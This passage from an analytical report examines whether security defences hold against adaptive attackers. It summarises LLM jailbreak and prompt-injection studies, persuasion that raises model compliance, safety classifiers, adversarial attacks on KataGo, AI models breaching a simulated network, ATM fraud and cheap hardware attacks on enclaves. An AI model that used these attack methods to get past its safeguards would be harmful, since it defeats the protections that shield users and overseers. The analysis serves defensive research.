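The evidence for Wei and colleagues' explanation is indirect, because the companies don't publish their safety training data. Still, the attacks worked less well when the researchers removed the feature that should have caused the conflict between objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explores the same explanation by combining attack techniques that models resist when each is used alone.

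### Human testers against automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether defences that resist automated attacks also resist human attackers. They chose four defences that change how a model is trained or how it processes a request internally. Each defence protected a version of the same small Llama 3 model, with no perplexity filter or separate safety classifier.

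The testers worked through 240 harmful tasks in an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers could try each task independently, each for up to 30 minutes. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the claimed successes. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and counted a task as broken if any of them succeeded.

On three of the defences, people's success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. The fourth, CYGNET, had blocked all the automated attacks in its designers' tests, but people succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks. Li and colleagues couldn't run their own automated attacks on CYGNET, so those two results come from different set-ups.

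A buyer who ranked defences by their results against automated attacks would also have been misled. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but human testers broke CYGNET more often than they broke RR.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap with machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. On 43 questions about biology with possible harmful uses, human testers' success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The testers had no time limit per question in this test and spent 240 hours in total.

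The human and automated attacks differed in several ways. Each automated attack sent a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the successful attacks on the 240 tasks took more than one turn. The extra turns may therefore explain much of the difference in results. But some automated attacks had access to the model's parameters, which the human testers lacked.

The successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average and needed no optimisation or special access, but most of the testers had experience testing at least three leading models before their release. Li and colleagues also describe human testing as orders of magnitude more costly than automated attacks. The results are good evidence that skilled conversation defeats defences that resist optimised prompts, but they don't show that a novice could do the same.

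### Single messages and conversations

A model that resists one kind of plain attack may not resist another. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 conversational attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time and conversational attacks 7.9% to 88.3%. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for eight of the models.

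| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24 | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34 | 88 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64 | 29 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65 | 31 |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 against single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate on single prompts and the lowest in conversations. A buyer who looked at only one of these failure rates could easily choose the wrong model.

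The Amazon results also show that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. A conversation can consist of one message, so by the containment argument the best conversation can't do worse than the best single prompt for the same request. The Nova models' lower rates in conversation must therefore reflect differences in the requests or techniques, or conversational attacks that were weaker than they could have been. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative, not causal.

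Success rates varied much more between models than between conversational strategies. Averaged over all 15 models, they ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Among single prompts, the most successful techniques included impersonation (37.5%) and light rewording (29.2%), neither of which requires optimisation.

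Cisco chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that companies may add to their products, so the rates don't estimate how often real users succeed. CFO Dive, a business news site, reported that the same researchers had earlier found open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable in conversations as with single prompts.

### Ordinary persuasion

The easiest change an attacker can make is to ask more persuasively. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making regulated substances. For each of seven principles from social psychology, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar one that didn't.

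The study collected 126,000 conversations, 500 for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

Commitment, which relies on people's wish to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to, raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Appeals to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%, and claims of authority from 25% to 35%. Flattery and similar attempts to be liked had one of the smallest effects, raising compliance from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a general ranking, because the results depended heavily on how they wrote each prompt.

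Their own control prompts support this warning. Average compliance with these prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although none was meant to contain any persuasion. The setting and format of a request may therefore matter more than any persuasion in it.

The overall rates would probably be lower for more dangerous requests. Meincke and colleagues picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, since persuasion can't show an effect if the answer never changes. They also counted partial answers separately from full ones and didn't test whether the instructions would work.

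In their earlier study, persuasion raised compliance by an older model, GPT-4o mini, from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the persuasion. The smaller effect on the newer models may reflect better resistance, but the earlier study also included an easier request, to insult the user. Both studies show that plain wording affects compliance, but neither compared persuasion with optimised prompts, so they don't show how it ranks against GCG.

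### Classifiers trained on varied inputs

A separate classifier can judge what a prompt or answer means, but it can still depend on superficial features. A simple formatting change cut the detection rate of Prompt Guard, a classifier Meta released in 2024, from 100% to 0.2%.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by training classifiers on a wide range of examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a constitution, a written description of what content to block and what to allow. The developers use it to generate large amounts of artificial training data, then vary the examples so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in different forms. They also add many harmless prompts and answers to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new data.

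The system uses two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. Checking the answer helps against very different attacks, because a string of gibberish and a persuasive appeal may lead to the same dangerous answer if both work. According to the paper, the output classifier counters many common strategies, including GCG and prompts filled with many examples.

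An attacker could also try to disguise the answer, but the input classifier checks for attempts to do so. Evading the classifiers is harder than getting past a perplexity filter, because the disguise must hide the meaning from them and still leave the attacker a usable answer.

The first system's output classifier judged answers without the rest of the conversation, so it could still miss an answer that looks harmless alone but is dangerous as a reply to a particular question. Training on more varied answers can't fully solve this, because the classifier still lacks that context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore uses classifiers that assess each answer in its full context.

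Reading every conversation this closely takes a lot of computing, so Perez and Sharma use two stages. A cheap classifier checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. As an illustration, if the cheap classifier costs 1% as much as the expensive one and passes on 1.5% of exchanges, the average cost is

$$0.01+0.015\times1=0.025$$

or one fortieth of the cost of using the expensive classifier every time. Perez and Sharma report a fortyfold saving, which also comes from small classifiers called linear probes. The saving is relative to their own single-stage version, not to the 2025 system.

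The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter rejected about 9% of harmless instructions. The two tests used different prompts, but the gap is large enough to show that broad protection doesn't require refusing many ordinary users.

Perez and Sharma's testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. No attack answered all eight of their target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. Li and colleagues' testers typically succeeded in about 15 minutes, but they had the easier task of getting one answer at a time.

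This result is strong evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between stopping optimised prompts and stopping plain ones. But it doesn't measure how often the safeguards block attacks, because an attack that got seven full answers would still have failed the test. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer may not need a universal jailbreak.

The classifiers also protect only against the kinds of content that the constitution describes. If the constitution omits a harmful subject, a user may be able to get content about it simply by asking, unless the model itself refuses. Varied training data helps the classifiers catch more ways of asking for the same thing, but the developers still have to decide which things to block.

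## Do defences tested on cheap attacks withstand clever ones?

Many developers test a defence by running attacks that have worked before against it and counting how many still succeed. This test is quick and easy to repeat, but a defence can block almost all of those attacks and still fail against the first attacker who studies how it works.

### What a list of known attacks measures

A filter that stored 1,000 known jailbreaks and blocked only exact matches would stop all of them in a test, but changing a single word would get any of them through. A model trained on known attacks is less crude but can have the same problem. It may learn to spot features that those attacks happen to share, such as a stock phrase, and miss a new attack that leaves them out.

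A longer list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If they were a random sample of the attacks the system will face, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be only

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

But attackers look for whatever works rather than drawing attacks at random. The developer may also have had the same 300 attacks available when building the defence.

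Known attacks are still worth rerunning, because a change to a model can reopen an old weakness. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress on that set, but the refusal rate for future attacks could differ.

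### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers to the prompt to keep the model on its intended task or stop it from giving harmful help.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that try to detect attacks.
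- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on a public set of fixed prompt injections. Data Sentinel's designers had also tested GCG and some simple adaptive attacks, and their detector caught almost all of them.

Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to break each defence.

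| Attacker | Defences attacked | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | RPO | GCG's standard procedure | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 32 sessions of five attempts per target | 98%, 100%, 100% and over 80% |
| Automated search | The other eight | Up to 800 queries per target | 71% to 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| People | The same eight | Over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes | At least one success in every scenario |

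The Data Sentinel figure instead measures how accurately the model did a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The model did this task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

Seven of the defences can be added to an existing model, which allows a direct comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for one standard injection template and the automated search. Protect AI's figures leave out some tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

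| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

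The GPT-5 Mini results show that developers can learn little from testing against a fixed attack. The fixed attack never succeeded on that model, whether it had one of these defences or none, but the search succeeded on 75% of targets when there was no defence.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack was a more useful test. The search succeeded least often against the two defences that stopped the fixed attack completely, although its 89% success rate against MELON was barely below the 90% against Protect AI and Model Armor. The fixed attack therefore ranked the defences in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how much protection they gave.

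Some of the gap comes from the number of attempts rather than adaptation, because the search could make up to 800 queries per target, while the template was a single fixed text. But successful searches usually took far fewer queries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence.

Nasr and colleagues' headline figure of more than 90% also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, none of the seven defences failed that often, and Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the search's success rate by more than a quarter. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise the success rates, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

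Knowing how the defence worked helped the attack but wasn't essential. Against MELON on the open-weight model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of it. A defence that depends on a secret can therefore lose part of its protection when its designers publish a paper describing it, but in this case the defence gave little protection even without that disclosure.

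In the 29 scenarios that both the human attackers and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

If human attackers each work alone, the 75% achieved by the best individual is the more relevant result, but if they share what they find, the relevant result is 100%, even when successes are rare. For example, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, but one success is enough if the finder publishes it.

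The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. On five of six models, people's submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

### A Go program that kept losing

Some of the clearest evidence on patching one attack at a time comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far better at Go than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it. These programs could play only legal moves, but during training they could run KataGo's network on any position.

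The first attacker took only 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), or 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead before choosing a move. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points.

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing while a pass could still affect the result, which completely blocked the trick. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. The new attacker still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move (a measure of how much it searches), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

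The new attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attacker isn't good at Go in general and loses even to amateurs. Finding the strategy took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as many as the passing trick took. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the new attacker also had to win when KataGo was using search.

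Human experts learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. They needed to be good at Go, but not nearly as good as the programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, adds positions from known attacks to the program's practice games. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness.

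All three defences did well against the original attacker. The version trained on known positions never lost to it, and the new type of network lost only 2.5% of games. All three did much worse against attackers trained specifically to beat them.

| Defence | New attacker's strategy | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's training as % of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
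| Known positions (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Known positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Smaller ring | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, learned without seeing earlier rounds | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. They look much the same to a human, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the rest. KataGo learned to stop the particular rings in its training data without learning a general defence against them.

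In the second defence, fixing a known weakness took far less compute than finding the next one, which shows why a good score against known attacks is so easy to get. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to beat the latest attacker took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much.

But the attacker that beat the May 2024 version was adapted from an earlier one, which took only about 293 further GPU-days, roughly an eighth of the compute used to find the original ring strategy. Adapting the original attacker to the new type of network took about 409 GPU-days. The figure for that attacker in the table is 467% because it includes the original attacker's training and compares the total with a defender that had trained for only 563 GPU-days.

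The defences did make some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version when the defender searched with 512 visits won only 4% when it searched with 4,096. A defender with enough computing power for the longer search would have been fairly safe from that attacker, but not from the one that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. KataGo plays far better than any human, and the attacker has few legal moves. But the attacker had the important advantage of practising against a version of KataGo that stayed fixed, as open-source software does once someone has downloaded it. A company that runs its own system can watch for suspicious practice and change the system in response.

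### Are clever attacks too rare to matter?

Few people can train a Go program for 2,223 GPU-days or break a well-defended chatbot by hand. So a defender with a limited budget might reasonably focus on stopping common attacks and accept the risk of a rare, clever one.

This reasoning considers only the discovery cost. If finding an attack costs D, repeating it costs r, and n people use it, the average cost per user is

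$$\frac{D}{n}+r$$

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to find and $5 to repeat. A single user pays $50,005, but if 1,000 people each use it once, the average is $55 per person. If the finder publishes it for free, everyone else pays only $5. The ring strategy followed this pattern, since one research group paid for the computing and other players needed only to learn the moves.

The argument depends on the attack working again, which requires that the finder share or sell it, that the next target have the same weakness, and that the defender not have fixed it yet. KataGo's developer fixed the original version of the ring attack, so anyone who copied it exactly would have stopped winning. The rarity argument is therefore stronger when a system's owner patches it quickly, or when each target takes new work to attack.

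The successful prompt injections that Nasr and colleagues found were mostly specific to one task and one target, so copying the exact text might not help another attacker much. But successful searches typically needed at most about a hundred queries, so attackers could share the search program instead of individual attacks and run it themselves.

### What automation does to the price of skill

Publication makes an attack easier to repeat, and AI can make it easier to discover. Some of the best recent evidence comes from attacks on computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

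Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike many such tests, it had no weakness planted for the attacker to find. The models had to obtain, without help, a secret that would give them administrative control of the research department's Windows computers.

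GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

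Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Someone using the public versions would first have to get round them, at extra cost.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack and responding to it.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the most recent security updates.
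- A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten equipment. This could raise or lower the cost, because cloud services often bring their own security tools, while careless users and old equipment usually make an attacker's job easier. AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the model's results.

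The $168 shows that the skilled work of studying a network and devising a way in can now cost less than a security consultant would charge for a day. That work is only one part of the cost of a break-in, and the figure is not an estimate of what it costs to break into a typical company.

Other measurements from 2026 support the same conclusion, though less directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite".

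A higher success rate makes an attack cheaper even if each attempt costs the same. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. Going from 14% to 63% would cut the average number of attempts per success from about seven to fewer than two. But this calculation overstates what repetition can do, because a model may solve some tasks every time and others never, as with the Elite tasks. The difficulty labels are also rough, since both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones.

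*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports a similar change in the search for weaknesses in internet-connected devices.

Defenders can use the same tools. In the Go experiments, the resources needed to find new attacks were the main limit on how many rounds of training Tseng and colleagues could run, so finding attacks more efficiently would allow more thorough training. A company could likewise pay for a run like AISI's against its own network before a criminal does. But the defender has to find and fix every serious weakness, because an attacker can succeed by using any one that remains.

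### What passing a cheap test supports

When a defence stops every attack on a list, the developer can conclude that those attacks, in that form, don't work against that version of the system. That is useful if many attackers copy published attacks unchanged. PIGuard, for example, cut the success rate of the fixed injection on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters like this can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

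A good score against cheap attacks doesn't show how much an adaptive attacker could do. It also doesn't show that the defence produced the score, since GPT-5 Mini scored perfectly without any defence. Training on more known attacks may improve the score without fixing the underlying weakness, as happened with KataGo. Withstanding a clever attack may also be weak evidence if the attack was faulty, as happens with gradient masking.

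To expect more than this, a developer needs another reason to think the defence will hold. One reason could be that skilled people have tried hard to break that defence and failed, as in the 1,700 hours of testing on *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This is still evidence from a search, so it gets weaker as attackers become better or cheaper.

A system's design can also give reason to expect a defence to withstand clever attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not test a group of defences in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. With these defences, an instruction hidden in an e-mail can't add a new action to the plan, however cleverly the attacker words it, so most of their attacks would have failed. This protection doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, but it suits only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read an e-mail before it can choose its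 next action.

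## What happened when classical systems were built to stop experts?

Banks protected their first cash machines with encryption meant to withstand a government intelligence agency. Thieves robbed customers by intercepting their post and watching them type their PINs. Processor makers later designed protected memory to keep out malicious software, but researchers got into it with about $10 of equipment. Google's account protection did better because its strongest sign-in check stopped both crude and skilled attackers.

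### How thieves robbed cash machines

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) examined how criminals stole money from cash machines. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, was advising hundreds of people who were suing British banks over withdrawals they said they hadn't made. During 1992, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed statements from the plaintiffs and other victims, and searched the published literature.

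Most machines used a variant of an IBM system. The bank used a secret key, called the PIN key, to encrypt each customer's account number with DES, the standard cipher of the time. It converted the result to decimal digits and took the first four as the "natural PIN". It could then add an offset, digit by digit, to let customers choose their own PIN. In Anderson's example, the account number gives a natural PIN of 0224, and an offset of 6565 changes it to 6789.

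Anyone with the PIN key could forge a card for any account, so the designers put most of their effort into keeping it secret. Two officials each carried half of a second key to the branch and typed it into the machine, and the bank encrypted the PIN key with this second key before sending it. Visa and Mastercard also expected banks to keep their keys in a security module, essentially a PC in a safe, so that programmers never saw a key or PIN unencrypted. These measures were meant to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees conspired.

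Most thieves didn't attack the encryption. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank didn't believe the customer's complaint, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. Two men convicted in Winchester watched customers type their PINs, then copied the account numbers from discarded receipts onto blank cards. Theft from the post accounted for about 30% of UK payment-card losses.

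One bank had kept thefts down by making its departments share control of unissued cards and PINs. A manager abolished the rule to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold.

Some banks also made PINs easy to guess. A thief who finds a card should have about a 1 in 3,333 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in three tries. But one bank chose credit-card PINs whose first and last digits had the same sum as the middle two, so that offline machines could check them. Only 670 of the 10,000 possible PINs have this property, and an offline machine would accept any of them.

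Another bank suggested that customers hide their PIN in a grid of letters by spelling out a four-letter word, and keep the grid next to the card. Only about two dozen words fit a typical grid, so a thief with three tries had a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the PIN. At a small institution, a programming error gave every customer the same PIN.

A large UK bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic stripe without tying it to the account number. A thief could put a victim's account number on their own card and keep using their own PIN, without breaking the cipher. Criminals took fifteen years to work this out, but one of the Winchester men then wrote it down, and the document apparently circulated in British prisons. Once the method was written down, others could repeat the attack with almost no effort.

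Anderson also lists the technical weaknesses that most worried equipment makers, such as flawed security modules and short keys. Only two had led to losses, and both could equally be called implementation mistakes. One of the two was presumably at a bank whose programmers never set up proper master keys for its encryption software. The bank's technicians could work out customers' PINs on their test equipment, and some sold this service to local criminals.

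Some systems had little or no encryption, and Anderson mentions no thefts from them, so encryption may not explain the shortage of technical attacks. One university's cash machine sent unencrypted PINs down several miles of telephone line. A network of more than forty banks spent five years "scrambling" its data by adding a constant. Elsewhere, finding one of the keys that banks shared by trying every possibility would have cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time. Organised criminals could have afforded this, but they could pick up receipts for free.

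Anderson worked for the plaintiffs, had to withhold some material for legal reasons, and didn't publish a count of frauds by type. The study is therefore much better evidence that simple methods were common and profitable than of the exact share of frauds that used them. A senior scientist at the US National Security Agency, who heard Anderson present some of the results, said that the vast majority of security failures there also came from details of implementation.

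A 2019 re-examination of the paper ended with 46 lessons for modern systems. Only a few concern cryptography. Many others deal with ordinary matters such as updates, staff training, outsourcing and company politics, and one is that experts may sometimes overestimate threats.

### What the designers and certifiers assumed

A system built to stop an intelligence agency couldn't stop a bank clerk, who has far less skill, and the containment argument explains why. The designers imagined a very capable attacker but considered only what that attacker might do to the encryption. Issuing a second card was not among the attacks they considered, so resistance to the expert did not guarantee that the system would prevent it.

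Anderson traces this threat model to the 1970s, when companies brought in cryptographers from government. Military systems stressed secrecy, so the banks built their technical and legal strategy around keeping the PIN secret. The designers also assumed that banks would have or hire the expertise to assemble a secure system from the parts they bought. But many banks didn't even buy security modules. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 processing centres had bought the modules by late 1990.

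The mistake lasted because banks learned little from their losses. Outside the United States, most banks told complaining customers that the system could not be wrong. Thefts by staff usually showed up at machines near the victim's home, and English banks took this as evidence that the customer had been careless. In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two transactions out of the three million made at cash machines each day. During the court case, the estimate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000.

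A product could have a security certificate and still have the same problem. ITSEC, a European evaluation scheme published in 1991, aimed to certify products as free of known technical loopholes. According to Anderson, it assumed that attackers would have the skills of a government signals agency and that implementation and operation would be "essentially error-free". Assuming expert attackers makes a test harder to pass, but this test left out nearly everything the thieves had actually done because it also assumed almost no errors in implementation or operation.

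Many security modules returned a warning when someone appeared to be experimenting with the keys. An evaluator could confirm that the warning worked, but few banks had written software to pass it on to anyone. The buyers most likely to rely on a certificate had no security experts, so they were also the least likely to operate the product without errors.

Anderson compares this to certifying a Boeing 747 as a basic trainer. The aircraft may be excellent, but a beginner can't fly it. The proposed remedy came from safety engineering. Manufacturers would list every known way the system could fail and explain how they had dealt with each, including through training and procedures. Certifiers would then test whether people with the expected level of skill could operate the equipment, and collect incident reports afterwards.

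This would have cost much more than testing a device in a laboratory, and no certifier can inspect every branch of every bank. A certificate that covers only the device is still useful if buyers understand what it leaves out. But Anderson cites a survey of US military organisations suggesting that buyers often didn't. Few of the organisations' systems used certified components effectively, and having such components available seems to have made designers complacent.

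### Processor enclaves and cheap hardware

A processor enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to let a customer run a program on a cloud company's computer without trusting the company. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation, a statement that genuine protected hardware is running the customer's code. Intel's enclaves are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. They are supposed to protect the program even if the attacker controls the operating system and can change any other software on the machine.

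That is a demanding threat model, but it excludes attackers who open the computer. Researchers published three inexpensive attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025.

| Attack | Published | Equipment cost | What the attacker does | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | Makes a memory module report a false size | Firmware update |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses while the computer is running | No fix planned |
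| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory | No fix planned |

Every memory module has a small chip that records the module's size for the processor. In BadRAM, the attacker alters this chip so that the module appears larger than it is. Two addresses can then lead to the same physical location, and the attacker uses one to reach data that the processor protects under the other. The researchers told Help Net Security that the equipment cost less than $10. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD announced a firmware fix that checks for duplicate addresses and recommended memory modules whose size information nobody can change.

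Battering RAM bypassed this kind of check. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. It behaves normally while the computer starts up. The attacker can then flip a switch to make it redirect protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The interposer created duplicate addresses after the check had finished, by a different method from the one the firmware fix had blocked.

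Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited the encryption method instead. The server enclaves encrypt each piece of data d at address a with a key k:

$$c=E_k(a,d)$$

When the same data is written to the same memory address again, its encrypted form is the same, so an attacker who records the traffic can match repeated values and gradually work out secrets without breaking the cipher. Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract an Intel attestation key from a computer with all its security updates. They could then sign false statements that an unprotected program was running in an enclave.

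Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than 1% of that price, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also broke an AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from malicious software. AMD had added it to stop earlier software attacks, but it didn't help against someone reading the data directly from the wires.

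These attacks use cheap equipment, but specialists had to discover them, although a less skilled person could probably repeat some of them from the published work. The attacker also needs access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well. Enclaves are meant to guard against dishonest operators, who already have that control.

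AMD and Intel both replied that physical attacks were outside their threat model. AMD gave this as its reason for planning no fix for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and again for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel said in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the new attack didn't change its earlier position. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, which would make a fix difficult.

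How good this reply is depends on who runs the computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a well-guarded data centre makes it much harder to install an interposer. A customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and technicians loses little. But KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways in, and many customers choose enclaves so that they don't have to trust the provider.

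The reply is weakest for blockchain networks that anyone can join with their own machine, because the attacker owns the computer and pays nothing for access. Chuang and colleagues extracted the master key of one such network, Secret, whose currency had a market value of $57 million. Several of these networks have since started checking that members' machines are in secure cloud facilities. This adds the missing physical protection, but users must once again trust the operator.

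More attacks followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small interposer that discards data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. DDRop didn't need Battering RAM's method, which a redesign of the memory connection had made impractical on newer machines. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, so AMD's enclave had weaknesses even against the attackers it was designed to stop.

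### Google's sign-in checks

When somebody signs in to a Google account from an unfamiliar place or device, Google may ask for further proof of identity. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how well these checks stopped real attackers in 2018. They studied three groups of attempts:

- 300,000 by bots, which try leaked or guessed passwords automatically on very large numbers of accounts.
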